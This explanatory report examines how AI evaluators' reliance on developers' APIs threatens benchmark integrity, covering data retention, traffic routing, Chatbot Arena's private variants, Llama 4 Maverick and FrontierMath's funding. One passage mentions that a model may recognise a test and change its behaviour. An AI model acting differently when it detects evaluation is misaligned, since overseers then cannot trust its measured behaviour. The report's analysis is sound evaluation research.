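# Integrity risks when AI evaluators rely on API access from the companies they rank

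## How an evaluator tests a model through its developer's API

An AI evaluator is an outside organisation that gives AI models questions or tasks and publishes the scores. Customers use the scores to choose between products, and developers, the companies that train the models, quote them at launches. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers also increasingly offer outside results to governments as evidence that a model is safe enough to release.

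A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers set during training that determine how it answers. Some developers publish their weights, so evaluators can run those models on their own machines. Most of the strongest commercial models are closed, meaning only the developer and its hosting partners hold the weights. To test a closed model, an evaluator sends questions over the internet to an endpoint, a hosted copy of the model reached through an API (application programming interface, a set of rules by which one program calls another). The company under test usually runs the endpoint, so it receives the questions, can often tell who is asking, and decides which model answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluators had only this kind of access as of December 2025.

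### The path of one question

Suppose an evaluator has 300 unpublished mathematics questions and wants to ask GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, one of them. OpenAI's public documentation describes most of the path the question takes.

The evaluator's script sends the developer a request containing the question, the name of the model and some settings, such as how much effort the model should spend on reasoning and how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it may produce. The script also attaches an API key, a secret string belonging to the evaluator's account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, each request counts as usage for a particular organisation and project. The developer can therefore identify the account before it reads the question, and can also identify the evaluator if the account was opened in the evaluator's own name.

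The developer's gateway, the servers that receive outside traffic, checks the key, gives the request an ID and counts it against the account's rate limit, which caps how many requests and tokens the account may use in a given time. The evaluator can read the ID, the processing time in milliseconds and the remaining allowance in the reply's headers. The developer has the same information for the whole run, and a benchmark run is fairly recognisable. For example, three hundred prompts in one template might arrive within minutes, perhaps several times over, because evaluators repeat questions to average out random variation in the answers.

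The evaluator cannot observe what happens next, or in what order, so the steps described here are schematic. The developer's systems log the request. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI judges it necessary to prevent harm. These logs may contain the full prompt and reply. Since March 2023, OpenAI has also committed not to train on API data unless the customer opts in.

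Some customers can get a stricter promise, zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering. OpenAI must first approve the customer and reserves the right to make particular models ineligible for particular customers, with written notice. Some features store data regardless. Not every developer has offered the same terms for its best models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a 30-day retention rule that Anthropic had set for business customers of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

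Safety classifiers, which are smaller models, then check the traffic for signs of misuse. A mathematics question will normally pass without the evaluator noticing the check, but a question from a hacking benchmark may be flagged. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the request can then fail with an error code, and that OpenAI can suspend the whole organisation's access to the model if suspicious traffic passes a threshold.

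Routing software sends the question to a machine and a model, which is usually but not always the model the evaluator named. OpenAI states that, for its cybersecurity models, access and behaviour depend on the approved organisation and project, and the model an alias points to can change. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how Codex, the company's coding product, passed requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2 when classifiers flagged them as high-risk. OpenAI announced this fallback and made the switch visible in request logs, but conceded that legitimate work would sometimes trigger it.

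Finally, the model produces an answer. The developer can record everything about this step, including any reasoning it hides from customers, but the evaluator gets only a short structured message. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* specifies that the message contains the text, the reason the model stopped, a model name, a time stamp and token counts, including the number of reasoning tokens. For some models, the evaluator can also request log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token and up to 20 alternatives to it. Another field, a fingerprint of the backend configuration, once helped customers notice changes behind the endpoint, but OpenAI has deprecated it. The developer's server writes the model name into the reply, and nothing in the message proves that the name is correct.

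Charnock and colleagues call this black-box access, meaning that the evaluator can query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and they count even log probabilities as such a view. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

### Faults that evaluators report

Much of what goes wrong when testing through an API is unintentional. Staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and publishes the results, consider bugs and instability at the API provider the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models. They ran several open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, through a range of hosting companies, and counted a call that still failed after retries as a wrong answer. Some hosts rejected requests because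 of rate limits, and some returned empty or cut-off replies or stopped at fewer tokens than they advertised. A few replies ran past a ten-minute timeout. In one case the reasoning effort setting was lost between OpenRouter, an intermediary, and Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss performed equally well at all three effort levels. For its public rankings, Epoch clears such errors before it reports a score, except in pathological cases. An evaluator with less time or money might well publish scores that count the host's errors against the model.

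These were mostly third-party hosts. Epoch's staff suggest the developer's own endpoint as a possible reference, but say it often has weaker data security guarantees, which discourages evaluators from using it for private questions. With an open-weight model, evaluators can at least choose between a third-party host and the developer's endpoint.

Developers' own endpoints can also distort scores. *ARE*, a 2025 paper on testing AI agents, reports lower scores through proprietary APIs, largely because rate limits kept agents from acting in time; the researchers left the results out because they could not reproduce them. *SPEAR*, a 2026 paper on automatic prompt improvement, describes runs in which 5 to 30 per cent of the items hit the rate limit. It also describes a scoring library that checked only whether the provider had returned an error, and so could mark a content-filter refusal as a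 wrong answer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that some servers drop the end of an overlong prompt without warning, so the model answers a question it has received only in part.

Overload makes these problems worse, and the measures taken to relieve it can too. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) describes an incident in which bursts of traffic and requests with unusually high sampling settings overwhelmed a service, causing errors and timeouts. The engineers responded by throttling individual clients and capping the sampling settings. A benchmark run that began before these changes and ended after them would have tested the model under two sets of conditions.

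Evaluators also suspect less visible changes when demand is high, especially quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision. A quantized model is cheaper to run but may answer somewhat worse. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) explains that providers have a motive to make such changes because large models are expensive to serve and customers want fast replies. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared endpoints with the published weights of the models they claimed to serve, and found that some differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have. But that evidence covers open-weight models, which have a published original for comparison. It is still only a suspicion that developers quietly serve weaker copies of their closed models at busy hours.

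### Four risks

Beyond these everyday faults, testing through a developer's API poses four risks to a ranking's integrity. The developer may keep the test questions. It may handle the evaluator's traffic differently from a customer's. The model under test may differ from the model on sale. And the evaluator may soften its work for fear of losing access. Any of these can result from an accident, a policy the developer is entitled to adopt, or cheating, and the evaluator often cannot tell which.

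Exposing test questions to a developer can lead to contamination, in which questions or answers get into a model's training data and raise its score without raising its ability. An engineer could cause this accidentally by building a training set from logs without noticing that they contain a benchmark. Retaining prompts for 30 days to catch abuse is a lawful policy that exposes the questions but doesn't itself contaminate anything. Training on the questions in breach of a written promise would be cheating. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, doubt that such a promise gives an evaluator much assurance. They find it unclear whether developers apply zero data retention to external evaluations at all, or whether anyone could verify it. This is why some benchmark makers send developers only a "semi-private" set of questions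 and withhold another set entirely. A developer can also use knowledge of a test to raise its score without training on the questions. For example, if it knows that an evaluator will count only the true positives a classifier finds, it can raise that number at the expense of other measures of performance.

Evaluation traffic can be treated differently for innocent reasons, such as a rate limit that a benchmark hits but an ordinary customer does not. Different treatment can also follow from open policy, as with OpenAI's cybersecurity fallback or the relaxed rate limits that some developers grant to evaluators. A dishonest developer could give the evaluator's account a better model, or more computation per answer, than customers get. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2015 notice of violation, software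 in certain Volkswagen cars used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the barometric pressure to infer whether the car was undergoing the federal test. When it was not, the software let the emission controls underperform. Volkswagen needed a way to detect tests because the cars were in other people's hands. An AI developer would not usually need one, since it usually knows that a test is taking place and controls the system throughout. The comparison is not evidence that any developer has cheated in this way. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour is a different problem, because this can happen without any action by the developer.

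The model an evaluator tests may differ from the released one for innocent reasons. The developer may update the model during a run. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports that the model behind an unchanged API name changed between two rounds of an audit, but could not establish why, because the replies from 2025 did not record which model had answered. The audit also ran each model only once per round, and could not distinguish a smaller change in a Claude model from noise. OpenAI advises customers to request pinned versions, which reduces this problem for anyone who trusts the version label. Other differences result from policy. A developer may provide an early version for testing before release and then continue its safety training, or provide a version without safeguards so that the evaluator can measure the model's full capabilities. A developer could also dishonestly substitute a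 different version for the test. Bucknall and colleagues see a standing incentive to do this, because the version that scores best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

Fear of losing access affects the evaluator rather than the model. A classifier can accidentally lock out a whole organisation in the middle of a security test. External evaluation is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away without penalty. A developer could also abuse its position by withdrawing access, or threatening to, as punishment for a bad score. But dependence on access can affect an evaluator even without a threat, and the best evidence of this comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous capabilities. METR takes no payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens that companies provide. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with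 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with companies had shaped the process. Participants could leave silently. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and it deserves some credit for disclosing these details, which few readers could have found out otherwise.

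Epoch AI compared the GPQA scores that developers reported for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores from its own runs, and found that most agreed closely. This makes it unlikely that developers invented or heavily inflated their scores. It is weaker evidence against contamination, which would raise both sets of scores.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues trace much of this to a conflict over information. Let $I_M$ be the information that the model owner $M$ (the developer) has, and $I_E$ the information that the evaluator $E$ has. The owner wants to keep $P_M \subset I_M$ from the evaluator, so that $P_M \cap I_E = \emptyset$, and the evaluator wants to keep $P_E \subset I_E$ from the owner, so that $P_E \cap I_M = \emptyset$. The evaluator also needs $R_E \subset I_M$ from the owner, and the owner needs $R_M \subset I_E$ from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists if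 one side needs something that the other wants to keep private, that is, if $P_M \cap R_E$ or $P_E \cap R_M$ is nonempty. If both are nonempty, the problem is mutual. Information here includes access to models and datasets, as well as assurances, such as that nobody is logging the prompts.

In the example of the 300 mathematics questions, the evaluator wants to know exactly which version of the model answered, so that readers can tell whether the score applies to the product on sale. The developer would rather not disclose the version, because the details may reveal how it built the model, so the version belongs to $P_M \cap R_E$. The developer also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed terms, and the obvious way to check is to read the prompts. The evaluator wants to keep the prompts private, so they belong to $P_E \cap R_M$. Both intersections are nonempty, so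 the problem is mutual. Testing through the developer's endpoint resolves it only for the developer. Once the script sends the questions, they are part of $I_M$ and the condition $P_E \cap I_M = \emptyset$ no longer holds, but the evaluator still hasn't been told the version.

An arbitrary ID for each model version looks easy to provide. It would let an evaluator check that two tests used the same model without learning anything about its design, although the evaluator would still have to trust the developer to attach the right ID. Sharing log probabilities is harder because, although they make a score more precise for the same number of questions, outsiders can also use them to work out details of the architecture. Bucknall and colleagues propose using legal agreements to address that risk.

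### The case for letting developers see the traffic

Developers have a serious reason to monitor API traffic. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) argues that some dangerous misuse becomes visible only across many interactions, for example when someone probes the safeguards repeatedly or spreads an attack over several accounts. If developers exempted anyone who claimed to be an evaluator, attackers could make the same claim to avoid monitoring. OpenAI's proposed compromise, Private Safety Processing, uses automated systems to look for patterns across related requests, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only a limited signal about the type of activity. If the system works as OpenAI describes, they would see much less of an evaluator's testing.

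Another argument is that developers can help evaluators test their models. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who, after the organisation now known as METR had audited one of their models, concluded that they could have made the audit more successful if they had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that the developer can instead give the evaluator more access and more information about the model, without seeing the test. The evaluator may then spend time rediscovering things the developer already knew, but they think independence may well be worth that time.

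They also consider the view that evaluations should be open to everyone, so that outsiders can judge their quality. They find this view compelling, but do not think it requires showing the questions to the developer. An accreditation body could vet evaluators instead, and how open a test is could depend on how sensitive it is.

The reply about help seems right, but it does less to answer the worry about misuse, because informing the evaluator better doesn't assure the developer about how the account is being used. For that, the paper suggests a neutral intermediary who can see both sides, or secure hardware. It acknowledges that an intermediary may be politically difficult and that secure hardware was still at an early stage at the time of writing.

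## Chatbot Arena: private variants and unequal data

Researchers at UC Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena in 2023 as a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Users keep adding new questions, so there is no fixed list for a developer to memorise. The site later took the name LMArena and is now a company called Arena. The blogger Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores.

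Arena depends on the companies it ranks, even though its questions are fresh. A closed model's answers come from its developer's endpoint, and if the model is unreleased, the developer also decides which version to enter and whether its score becomes public.

### From votes to scores

In each comparison, which Arena calls a battle, a user types a prompt, sees two models' replies side by side, and picks one or declares a tie. Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking.

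To turn votes into scores, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that resembles the Elo ratings in chess. Each model $i$ has a strength $\beta_i$, and the probability that it beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta_j - \beta_i}}.$$

Arena finds the model strengths $\beta_i$ that best fit the recorded votes and rescales them to scores of $1000 + \frac{400}{\ln 10}\beta_i$. On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of its battles against the weaker model, and one with a 10-point lead about 51 per cent. Arena can rank two models that have never met, as long as other opponents connect them. But the method assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample of how each model performs.

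To test an unreleased model, a developer gives Arena access to an endpoint, and Arena enters the model in battles under a codename such as "spider" or "enigma". Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model sooner. It then reports the result privately to the developer and removes the model. A score appears on the public leaderboard only if the developer releases that model. Arena argues that developers try out many versions before a launch anyway, and that testing them on Arena gives the public some influence on which version they choose.

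### Twenty-seven codenames

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers were using this service in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of them worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and they disclosed that interest. They had noticed that one of Cohere's open-weight models seemed to appear in fewer battles than closed rivals. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several variants.

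The researchers assembled records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Arena's published data left out private models, so the researchers also wrote a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and prompted the anonymous models to identify themselves. Arena discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ranking.

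*The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Cohere had four variants on the main leaderboard, all entered by the researchers as experiments. They found none from academic labs. The abstract of the version presented at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, still gives the count of 27 but refers to Meta only as "one provider".

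The count relies on the models' replies about who made them, which can be wrong. Llama is also an open-weight family, so another company's model built on it could name Meta as its maker. Seven of the 27 attributions rest on four or fewer replies each. On the other hand, the script covered only about 150 battles a day, and 14 other private models never gave a usable answer, so the true number could be somewhat lower or higher than 27. Meta may also have tested more private models than usual in the months before a launch. In its published reply, Arena disputed six of the paper's claims, but not this count.

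Arena disputed that it had an "unstated policy" of favouring large companies. It pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. Arena added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. But in the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants. That suggests the existing policy had not made this clear, and a small lab could have read it without realising that larger companies were testing multiple variants. Singh and colleagues have good evidence that developers used the service unequally, but they do not show that Arena turned anyone away.

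### Picking the best of 27

A developer that tests 27 variants can release the one with the highest score and leave the other 26 scores unpublished, which Singh and colleagues call retraction. At the time, Arena listed a model once it had 2,000 votes, including votes from before its release. If a variant had scored well by chance in private testing, those votes therefore still counted toward its score on the public leaderboard.

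The size of this effect is easiest to see if all 27 variants are equally good. Suppose each has the same true score, and Arena measures each with an independent, normally distributed error. The highest of 27 such measurements will, on average, be about 2.0 standard errors above the true score. For a model that faces evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues derive a standard error of

$$\sigma = \frac{347.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

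points after $n$ votes. That comes to 6.3 points after 3,000 votes, so the developer can expect to publish a score about 13 points too high. After only 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points and the expected excess is 22. (The paper uses the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ for $N$ variants, which gives 2.6 standard errors for 27 variants. The approximation improves as $N$ grows but is too high here.)

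New votes reduce the error because the developer did not use them to select the variant. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the original 3,000, the expected excess falls from about 13 points to 8. If it uses only the new votes, the expected excess is zero.

In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives 14 points for 50 identical variants, and the paper's approximation gives 18, so the two sides roughly agree about this case. They disagree about the much larger gains in a simulation where the variants differ in quality. The main text of the paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from testing only 10. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. Arena is right, and the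 simulation can't be used to work out how much any actual developer gained.

If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. After 3,000 votes each, the measured scores will have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2} \approx 21$ points, and the best of 27 should score about 42 points above the average. About 4 of those points are luck. The other 38 are real, because the chosen variant will keep winning more votes than the other variants after release. Singh and colleagues treat the whole gain as inflation, whereas Arena argues that a good benchmark ought to help developers find their best model.

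Arena has the stronger statistical argument here, but its answer does not settle whether the ranking is fair. A company that submits one variant will, on average, get one of average quality for that company, while a company that submits 27 will get something close to its best. The ranking therefore partly reflects how many variants each company submitted. Selection also favours whatever Arena's voters like, which may differ from what customers want.

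In March 2025, the researchers also tried private testing themselves, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different codenames without telling Arena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but noise alone is enough for a developer to benefit from picking the higher score. The experiment fairly illustrates this mechanism, though two copies are far too few to measure the average benefit.

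### Llama 4 Maverick

When a company releases its best-scoring variant, customers at least get the model that earned the score, but in April 2025 Meta's ranked model differed from the one it released. Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model, and an entry called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" stood second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version in the Arena's battles.

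Meta told TechCrunch, in a statement that AI News reproduced, that the experimental entry was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's favour that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that the entry's name included the word "experimental". But Meta did not indicate that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

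Arena blamed Meta and also changed its own rules. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April, Arena said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect" and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the battles; The Decoder (2025) reported that they included the prompts, replies and users' preferences. Arena also added the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard. It ranked 32nd, according to a post on X that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Several older models ranked above it, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

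Whether Meta meant to mislead anyone is harder to establish. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms and criticising the company's AI operation generally, but his account fits what Meta had already admitted about Arena, and he was senior enough to have known.

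Because Maverick was an open-weight model, Arena could rank the published version separately, and anyone could compare its style with the responses in the battles. If Meta had kept the weights private, Arena could have compared only Meta's own endpoints, and users would have been much less likely to notice a subtler change.

### Who receives the prompts

In each battle, Arena sends the user's prompt to two models. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer running its own endpoint can collect every Arena prompt that reaches its models. A developer whose open-weight model runs on someone else's servers can't collect prompts this way, but at the time of the study it could use the data that Arena published or ask for 20 per cent of the data involving its own models.

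Cohere's logs show that a developer can collect Arena prompts through its own API. The researchers obtained 567,319 entries from requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's API, covering public models and three private variants. They also found that running three variants instead of one raised the share of prompts collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Private testing can therefore give a developer more prompts, as well as more scores to choose from. An API request would not normally include the rival model's answer or the user's vote, but Arena separately shares some of that information with developers.

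Old prompts are useful because users submit some of them again. The researchers examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from the logs and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the monthly totals by an average of 20 per cent. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January 2025. Most prompts were new each month, but a developer with a large log could anticipate some of them.

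The developers that tested many variants also received much of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate, from the number of battles each model appeared in, that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google 19.2 per cent. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8 per cent. A group of 83 open-weight models received 29.7 per cent, and another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.9 per cent. These are shares of requests to models, not of unique prompts, because two developers can receive the same prompt.

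LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9 per cent, and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. But the paper's two categories of open model add up to 38.6 per cent, so much of this dispute seems to be about labels. The figures may also measure different things. LMArena has said elsewhere that over 40 per cent of battles include an open model. Each battle has two participants, so open models could appear in 40 per cent of battles while giving far fewer than 40 per cent of the answers.

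The imbalance arises partly because Arena shows some models more often than others. On the busiest day the researchers recorded for each company, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in about 34 per cent of battles, compared with 22 per cent for xAI, 18 per cent for Meta, and 3.3 per cent for Reka, a small startup. These are rough estimates; OpenAI's figure comes from 34 appearances in 100 battles on one day. Google's peak belonged to "enigma", one of its private variants. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. That is sensible for a website, but it also means that the companies already in the lead collect more prompts.

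Retirement widens the gap further. Arena listed 47 models as retired, but the researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing. This had happened to 88 per cent of open-weight models, 89 per cent of fully open-source ones and 80 per cent of proprietary ones, a fairly modest difference. Retirement can also affect the ranking directly, because the questions change over time and a retired model's results come only from the older ones. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final order. The researchers designed the simulation to show that this could happen, and it does not measure how far off Arena's real ranking was.

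### The 112 per cent gain

To estimate the value of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for 1,300 steps each, with 128 examples per step. The copies differed only in the share of training examples that came from Arena battles, which was 0, 30 or 70 per cent. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

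The researchers then gave each model 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena built from its users' questions. GPT-4o compared the answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
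| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent is the "up to 112%" gain in the paper's abstract, since $(49.9 - 23.5)/23.5 \approx 1.12$. The absolute gain is 26.4 percentage points, which brought the Cohere model level with the Llama model. The 112 per cent figure does not mean that a developer can raise its Arena score by that much, or that a leading model would improve as much as this small one did.

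Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so it cannot support a claim about human votes on Arena. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard partly because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. But that correlation is across different models, and does not guarantee that a gain from this kind of training would also appear in Arena's human votes. I expect some of it would, because the prompts come from the same population, but the experiment does not measure how much.

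The researchers concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. The scores also raised the question of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of the underlying skill. Alternatively, Arena data might simply be good training material for answering open-ended questions, a skill that a multiple-choice test hardly measures. A second open-ended test, with questions from outside Arena, would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

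The experiment also does not show that any ranked company trained on prompts from its API logs. Singh and colleagues think developers probably use the data, given how valuable a high rank is, but they offer no direct evidence. Such use would not necessarily break Arena's rules, because Arena tells its users that it may share their conversations with developers working to improve their models.

### Arena's rules and revenue since 2025

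Singh and colleagues asked Arena to permanently publish every variant's score and to limit how many variants a company could test, perhaps to three at a time. They also wanted Arena to retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose battles based on which scores were most uncertain, and list every model it removed. Arena agreed to the list, and in its policy of 27 May (LMArena, 2025) it promised a public record of retired models from 15 June. The policy set no fixed limit on variants and still allowed developers to withdraw a private model without publishing its score.

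The May policy dealt with lucky scores by marking a model "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if its developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. A company that tested exactly 10 identical variants was exempt and could still expect a score about 10 points too high after 3,000 votes. Arena has since closed this gap. The policy in force by October 2026 marks the score of any anonymously tested model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", though Arena no longer specifies how many.

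Arena also has a rule for cases like Maverick. A developer that wants a score for a model before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and must keep the model available for at least 30 days. If Arena determines that the versions differ, it removes the model until it can be retested. For a closed model, the rule still depends heavily on the developer's word, because the policy describes no method of comparing the two versions. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) also let developers choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. The later version omits the sentence allowing this.

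In May 2025, LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard from 1 July. In both 2026 versions of its policy, Arena promises to publish only a fraction of the data it collects. It still shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve. The 2025 policy capped the sample of votes provided with a private result at 20 per cent, but the 2026 versions state no limit.

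Arena now earns money from companies it ranks. It sells evaluations to model labs, other businesses and developers, according to its FAQ. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so this figure reflects the current rate of sales, which is not guaranteed to continue. In October, Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

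None of this shows that a customer has bought a better rank, and the votes still come from the public. But Arena decides how often models appear, when to retire them, how many variants to accept and how to enforce its rules. It makes those decisions about companies that supply its endpoints and may also be paying customers, a situation that conflict-of-interest standards are meant to control. The Next Web's report does not break the revenue down by customer, so it does not show how much Arena would lose if a leading developer stopped being a customer.

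## FrontierMath: a benchmark paid for and owned by a developer it ranks

Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems, in 2024 with money from OpenAI, one of the companies the benchmark ranks. OpenAI owns most of the problems, whereas Arena, which sells evaluations to companies it ranks, gets its questions from the public. OpenAI also received most of the solutions to the FrontierMath problems. Nobody has shown that it misused them, but when OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024, the public did not know that it had the solutions, and neither did many of the mathematicians who had written the problems.

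### The contract and the late disclosure

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model submits its answer as a short Python function, so a computer can grade it. When Epoch published its paper on the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 per cent of the problems.

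Epoch AI made the terms of the deal public in January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems. It owned them and had both the questions and the solutions, apart from a holdout set that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and solutions with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for this before the November announcement but did not get it in time, so the first versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI.

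On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath. Epoch, which by then had permission, acknowledged OpenAI's support in the paper the same day, but still did not explain who owned the problems or who could read the solutions.

That explanation came only after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors did not know about the connection, as Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. Epoch AI later acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work and that it had not done so systematically, so the contract was only a partial excuse.

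### A verbal promise not to train

Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. A written promise would have been just as hard for an outsider to verify, though easier to enforce if evidence of a breach emerged.

The promise, as Besiroglu described it, also did not rule out other uses. OpenAI could run its own models on the problems, which is how it obtained the o3 score. Without training on the problems, a team could test successive versions of a model on them and keep whatever changes raise the score, or write new training problems that resemble them. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI should disclose any such indirect use. Nat McAleese, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. His denial covers more than the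 promise did, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine. But he said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*.

### What a holdout set can establish

A holdout set is a set of test questions that the evaluator withholds from someone who has seen the rest of the benchmark. If a developer has trained on the shared questions, its model should do better on them than on the withheld ones. The comparison is fair only if both sets are equally hard, so Epoch planned to pick the holdout problems at random from a larger batch of new problems.

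Epoch's staff gave conflicting accounts of this set. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed and OpenAI had not seen it. Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, and promised an "airtight" test in which OpenAI would have "zero prior exposure" to the problems. Within days, Epoch clarified that it was finalising 50 problems and that OpenAI would receive their statements but not their solutions. The problems whose solutions Epoch now withholds from OpenAI belong to a collection dated 28 February 2025, so Epoch had apparently finished them by then, about ten weeks after the o3 announcement.

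The economist Paul Romer considered this a sham. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that if Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the problems, so could OpenAI, perhaps even the same mathematicians. He is right that withholding only the solutions falls well short of what Glazer had promised. It still has some value, because a developer that wanted to cheat would have to commission dozens of difficult solutions, and people outside the company would probably know about it. It also limits accidental contamination, because an engineer who mistakenly added Epoch's solutions to a training set could not include the withheld ones.

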